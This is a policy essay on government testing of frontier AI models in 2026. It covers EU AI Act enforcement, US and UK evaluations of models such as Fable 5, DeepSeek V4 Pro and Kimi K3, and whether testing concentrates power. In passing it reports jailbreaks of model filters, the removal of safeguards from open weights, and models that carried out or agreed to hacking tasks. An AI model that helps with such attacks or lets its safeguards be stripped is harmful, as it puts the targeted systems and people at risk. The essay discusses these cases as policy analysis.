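A company that signs the code's safety chapter must define risk levels in advance, in terms of measurable capabilities. It must then decide whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must take further action, such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or keeping it off the market. The company must also send a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules.

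The code calls for independent outside evaluators as well as the company's own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluators if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a great deal while so few evaluators exist.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about a risk to the whole EU, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's global annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company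 with revenue of €20 billion, that is up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation under the American state laws.

Developers don't need the Commission's approval before a launch, and they write their own risk levels, so a company could still set them too high. The Act also doesn't name a test score at which the Commission must act. But a developer in Anthropic's position would know which law applied, what kind of evidence the Commission needed and how to challenge the decision in court. However, the Commission would probably need far longer than a day to evaluate a reported jailbreak, which is a serious weakness if the jailbreak is dangerous. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell how it will use them.

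### Decisions that would show testing works

The best evidence would be a consistent difference in how often models are restricted, depending on whether they cross a threshold. Suppose companies release 40 important models over two years, and ten of them cross a published threshold. If developers or governments restrict eight of those ten and only two of the other 30, the test results clearly affect release decisions. If they restrict three of the ten and nine of the other 30, the rate is 30% in both groups, and the decisions depend on something other than the tests.

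This count could miss some of the benefit. A developer that expects a strict test may strengthen its safeguards beforehand and pass, so the test changes the model without changing its release date. Records of what developers fixed in the weeks before each test would show this.

Restrictions should also end for a stated reason. When a developer fixes a flaw, testers should repeat the test that found it, and the restriction should end if the model passes. This partly happened with Fable 5, when CAISI tested the new filter before the model returned. But the Commerce Department also relied on Anthropic's promises about future cooperation, so outsiders can't tell how much the test contributed to the decision.

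Similar results should lead to similar decisions whichever company built the model. The decision to restrict Fable 5 doesn't meet that standard if Anthropic is right that eight other models could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, because the government restricted none of them for it. Officials could answer that Fable 5 had much greater abilities behind its filters. That would be a good reason for a stricter standard, but they would have to show that they apply it to every model with those abilities. Anthropic has fought publicly with this administration, so we can't tell from its case whether they do. A better test would be how officials treat a company on good terms with the White House whose model crosses the same threshold a week before launch.

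## Does testing spread power over AI or concentrate it?

If officials go easy on a friendly company and hard on a hostile one, a testing scheme gives them power over the industry without making anyone safer. Clark hoped testing would help balance power. In a note published with the UN speech, he wrote that many people treat AI safety as a more important issue than the concentration of power, but that the two are linked. He thought that if the world made AI safe but left its development in a few hands, society could become so unstable that the safety "may not mean much".

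Clark told the Security Council that without public investment in tests, governments risked regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Officials who can't measure a model have to ask its developer what it can do, what a proposed rule would cost and whether the last rule worked, but with their own testers they could check the answers.

Clark called the prediction about instability "somewhat controversial" and gave no evidence for it. The claim about capture is more modest, and some evidence on it has appeared since 2023.

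### Building, knowledge and authority

Power over AI can mean the ability to build the best models, knowledge of what they can do, or authority to decide who may use them. Testing affects each differently.

Very few companies build frontier models. When Google, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that all five major American frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were now taking part. The exact number depends on who is counting. Six companies signed the White House accord in September, including Meta and Nvidia but not Microsoft.

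In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It concluded that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the frontier of open-weight AI (models that anyone can download and run). But the Chinese models still trail the best American ones.

Testing does little to change who can build a frontier model, since that takes computers, data and money, but it can change what outsiders know. When DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released its V4 Pro model in April 2026, it was about two months behind the American leaders by the company's own figures. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, included some that were not public, and put the gap at about eight months. Britain's AISI tested only hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and also found a wider gap than DeepSeek's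 figures suggested.

| Model | What testers compared | Months behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields (American government) | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Separate hacking tasks (British government) | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Attack on a simulated network (British government) | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks (British government) | 4 |
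| GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network (British government) | Almost 7 |

These gaps cover different skills, so they shouldn't be averaged. But they show that public testers can correct a developer's flattering account of its own model. Clark wanted governments to reduce this advantage that developers have in knowledge about their models.

Without outside tests, the developer alone decides whether to release a model. A test result gives officials a reason to take part in that decision, and it may give them grounds to take it over. Testing can therefore concentrate authority over release even as it spreads knowledge about the model.

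With so few developers, it is feasible for a public body to test every frontier model and get to know each company well. Testing is also more necessary, because a flaw in one model reaches a large share of all users. But the small number also gives the companies a strong bargaining position, because officials lose access to a fifth of the leading American developers if one withdraws from voluntary testing.

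### Whether tests favour large companies

The first objection to requiring tests is that only large companies can afford them. A thorough audit costs about the same for a small developer as for a large one. An audit costing $1 million would add 0.05% to the costs of a developer that spends $2 billion a year, but 5% to those of one that spends $20 million. Large companies could welcome a testing requirement because it keeps out competitors. In 2024, Anthropic warned that industry-led groups might favour expensive requirements because big companies can spend more on complying.

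Anthropic's answer was to test only a few of the largest models and have governments pay to build the tests. American law so far largely matches the first part. California's heaviest duties, for example, fall only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. If large companies had captured these rules to keep out small ones, they would probably have spread the burden more widely.

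Public funding also makes sense because running an existing test is often cheap. AISI paid roughly $85 in computing for one attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at AISI's 32-step network attack test. Paying experts to design the test and interpret the results costs more. A government can pay for much of the design work once and let everyone use it, as AISI does with its free software, Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that, with steady government support, Inspect could greatly lower costs for new testing firms. More testing firms would probably lower prices for small developers.

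A narrow scope could miss a dangerous model built by a small company. Many rules use a threshold of training compute as a sign of danger. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that better algorithms make such thresholds less effective over time, and that cheap additional training can change what a model can do without pushing it over the threshold. A rule based on capability would catch these models, but someone would have to measure every developer's models to find out which ones it covers. Anthropic's two-stage testing would be a reasonable compromise if the government ran the first screen for free.

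Narrow scope and public money don't help a company that can't find out what the rules are. Before the White House briefed selected companies on its secret testing framework in August 2026, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies outside the briefing might face a complicated choice about opting in. De Mooy expects companies that complete the government's review to use it as a selling point. If customers come to expect the review, a start-up that doesn't know the right officials would be at a disadvantage, even if the review is free.

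### Models that nobody can recall

Testing may also restrict open models the most. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can add a filter, watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this, and users can often remove the safeguards it trained into the model. A closed model that turns out to be dangerous might therefore still be sold with filters, as Fable 5 was, while an open model with the same abilities could not be released safely.

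This matters for concentration because open models give their users some independence. According to AISI, users can run the model privately, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it because the provider can't change or discontinue it. Customers of Fable 5, who lost access for 19 days in June 2026, would have valued that reliability. Open models also let more organizations test them. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud computers without relying on DeepSeek's continued cooperation, and a university with enough computing power could do the same.

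Anthropic, which mainly sells closed models, replied in 2024 that legitimate third parties should apply the same tests to open and closed models. It is fair to ask the same question about both, but the results won't be equal. Testers should compare how dangerous each model would be in the condition an attacker could get it into. That means allowing for jailbreaks and theft if the model is closed, and also for users retraining it if it is open.

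Such a test would still favour closed models among those with dangerous abilities, because people can remove an open model's safeguards more easily. It would also protect open developers from a blanket ban, because a model without dangerous abilities would pass even if people could easily remove its safeguards. Anthropic thought in 2024 that the vast majority of AI systems, perhaps all of them, were safe to release openly.

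That judgement needs checking again for the strongest open models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the leading models, but no longer harmless. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that it completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. In a test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so in 20 cases on average. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

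The two institutes published this result on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. It could warn defenders, but neither institute had any authority over a Chinese company's release. That lack of authority is a serious problem for rules on open models. In August The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* reported that the administration might bring open models into its framework. If that slowed only American developers, customers who wanted an open model would turn to Chinese ones, and the risk would remain. The case for testing open models is therefore much stronger than the case for restricting them in only one country.

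### One agency

The government, as well as companies, could end up with too much power. The Federation of American Scientists objects that under the June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake.

The director's role is slightly smaller than that, because the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency also help to build the hacking test behind the standard (Hickok, 2026, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*). But all three are parts of the same administration. Hickok adds that the order requires no public summary for Congress and gives government auditors no role. Smaller AI companies, academics and journalists therefore can't find out where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently.

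The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments before the agencies make a final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers for money. But they depend on the government, and some already work for the agencies they would be checking. They would probably catch technical errors but might be less willing to challenge a decision their sponsors wanted.

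The choice of "trusted partners", who get a covered model early, raises a similar problem. An essay in Just Security points out that the order never defines the term and doesn't specify how long early access lasts or on what terms anyone else gets the model. De Mooy put the number of organisations with access at roughly 100 in August and found no published criteria for choosing them. Early access could be very valuable. A security firm that gets a powerful model two months before a rival can find flaws in its clients' software first and use the results to win customers.

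Whoever chooses which defenders go first shouldn't hide the criteria, even if there are good reasons not to name every defender. The federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, so that a small water company with no contacts in Washington could qualify because people depend on it.

Officials who control access can also ask for favours. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, warns that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, which might start with safety and end with limits on speech. Public evidence of such a bargain over speech is lacking, but companies would have little reason to reveal one. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes decisions about access moving quietly out of open politics. The government can keep its test questions secret without removing those decisions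 from public debate. De Mooy notes that the government used to publish the encryption strength that triggered export controls, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

### The request to keep models from Britain

In September 2026 the US government used its influence over American developers to try to delay another government's testing. The Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until American agencies had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called the request the second blow to the institute that month.

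A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That is a sensible reason for a short delay, since a new model might find flaws in government networks. But the official also justified the policy by saying "they're American companies", which claims control based on nationality. That reason would apply even to a model that posed no danger to those networks.

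The US reversed the request within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again give AISI early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who say the interruption lasted 17 days, conclude that the institute can no longer take its access for granted. Two days after the Telegraph's report, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed it as unclear whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

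The brief interruption probably did little direct harm, but it showed that AISI needs both the US government's tolerance and the companies' goodwill, and that a single request could affect its access to two of the world's leading developers. Most of the few companies that build frontier models are in one country, which makes it easy for that country's government to control who tests the models.

Losing the second tester permanently would matter because a government that wanted to promote its own industry would have a reason to keep worrying findings quiet. AISI published one such finding, about GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks, on 28 September, during the interruption.

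### Testing a rival country's models

CAISI's work on Chinese models raises the same worry. In its AI Action Plan, the administration tells CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China and to assess the state of international competition. NIST describes CAISI as a key part of its efforts "to secure and advance American leadership in AI". A body with that purpose might be tempted to make foreign models look bad.

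The measurements themselves look sound. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to check that it was running the model correctly. It also reported a result unfavorable to American companies: V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. AISI's tests, shown in the table above, support the finding that DeepSeek's benchmarks made its model look too strong.

The bias is more likely to be in which results CAISI publishes. According to a second essay in Just Security, CAISI has released five reports on Chinese open models since January 2025. One DeepSeek model agreed to every request for help with hacking and online scams. The essay uses such findings to argue that the United States should "degrade China’s AI developers". CAISI has published much less about the American models it tests by agreement. Readers could easily conclude that Chinese models have more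 faults, when part of the difference is that CAISI publishes more of their faults.

Officials can also withhold findings about Chinese models. In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI refused to publish what it had found about manipulated content in those models. Some Republicans want more publication too. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) argued in a letter that CAISI's research makes the American market more competitive, both among companies that build models and among those that build tests. Publication would help small companies most, because they can't afford to run all the tests themselves. Publishing CAISI's results for American models on the same terms would be fairer still.

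### Power that misuse tests do not measure

Clark asked the Security Council to think of AI as a form of labour that companies can sell, and said anyone who can supply a substitute for human labour will become more influential. Even perfect tests, open to everyone, would not address much of Clark's concern, because that influence doesn't depend on the model being dangerous.

A model that refuses every harmful request and never acts against its instructions would pass every test for misuse and safety flaws. But if it did the accounts for half the businesses in a country, the company that owned it could still raise prices, cut off a customer it disliked, or threaten to leave if the government taxed it. Passing the tests might even increase this power, because more businesses would trust the model and come to depend on it.

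Competition law, taxation and rules that make it easy to switch suppliers deal with concentrated power over AI more directly than testing does. In 2024 Anthropic also supported public computing centres where universities could study frontier models and develop their own. These centres could spread the ability to build AI, which testing can't do, but they would need enormous budgets to keep up with the leading companies.

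Clark's main message to the Council was that governments "cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private sector actors". The proposal he called most useful would share only knowledge about AI and leave its development to companies. The two positions are consistent, since he argued that larger policies would fail without good measurement. But if a government built excellent tests and did nothing more, it would learn a lot about a few very powerful companies while doing little to reduce their power.

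### Entry, costs and who can read the results

Independent testers could check whether testing rules protect the leading companies by counting the developers whose best model is within six months of the frontier, before and after a rule takes effect. The trend so far is towards more competition, at least in hacking ability. AISI found that open models trailed the frontier by six to ten months through most of 2025 but only four to seven by mid-2026. Hardly any developers were legally required to accept outside tests in that period, so the change can't be attributed to testing.

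Simply counting developers could mislead, because the price of computing also affects who can enter. It would be better to compare developers just above and just below a legal limit. If many stop growing at $490 million in revenue, or sell themselves to a larger company before they reach $500 million, the duties that apply above $500 million are probably too expensive.

Developers could also publish what they spend on complying with testing rules. If testing takes 0.1% of a large company's development budget and 0.3% of a small one's, it is unlikely to keep anyone out. If the small company's share is 10%, governments should pay for more of the work or exempt more companies. Illinois's compulsory audits, which start in 2028, could provide the first good figures if developers disclose the fees.

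The easiest thing to check is how many people can read the results. De Mooy wants yearly public statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. The United States became less open in 2026, when officials told CAISI to pause its public reports and kept the new framework secret. At the end of that year, neither a ten-person start-up, a British official nor a member of Congress could find out from public documents whether a particular model counted as covered, and why.
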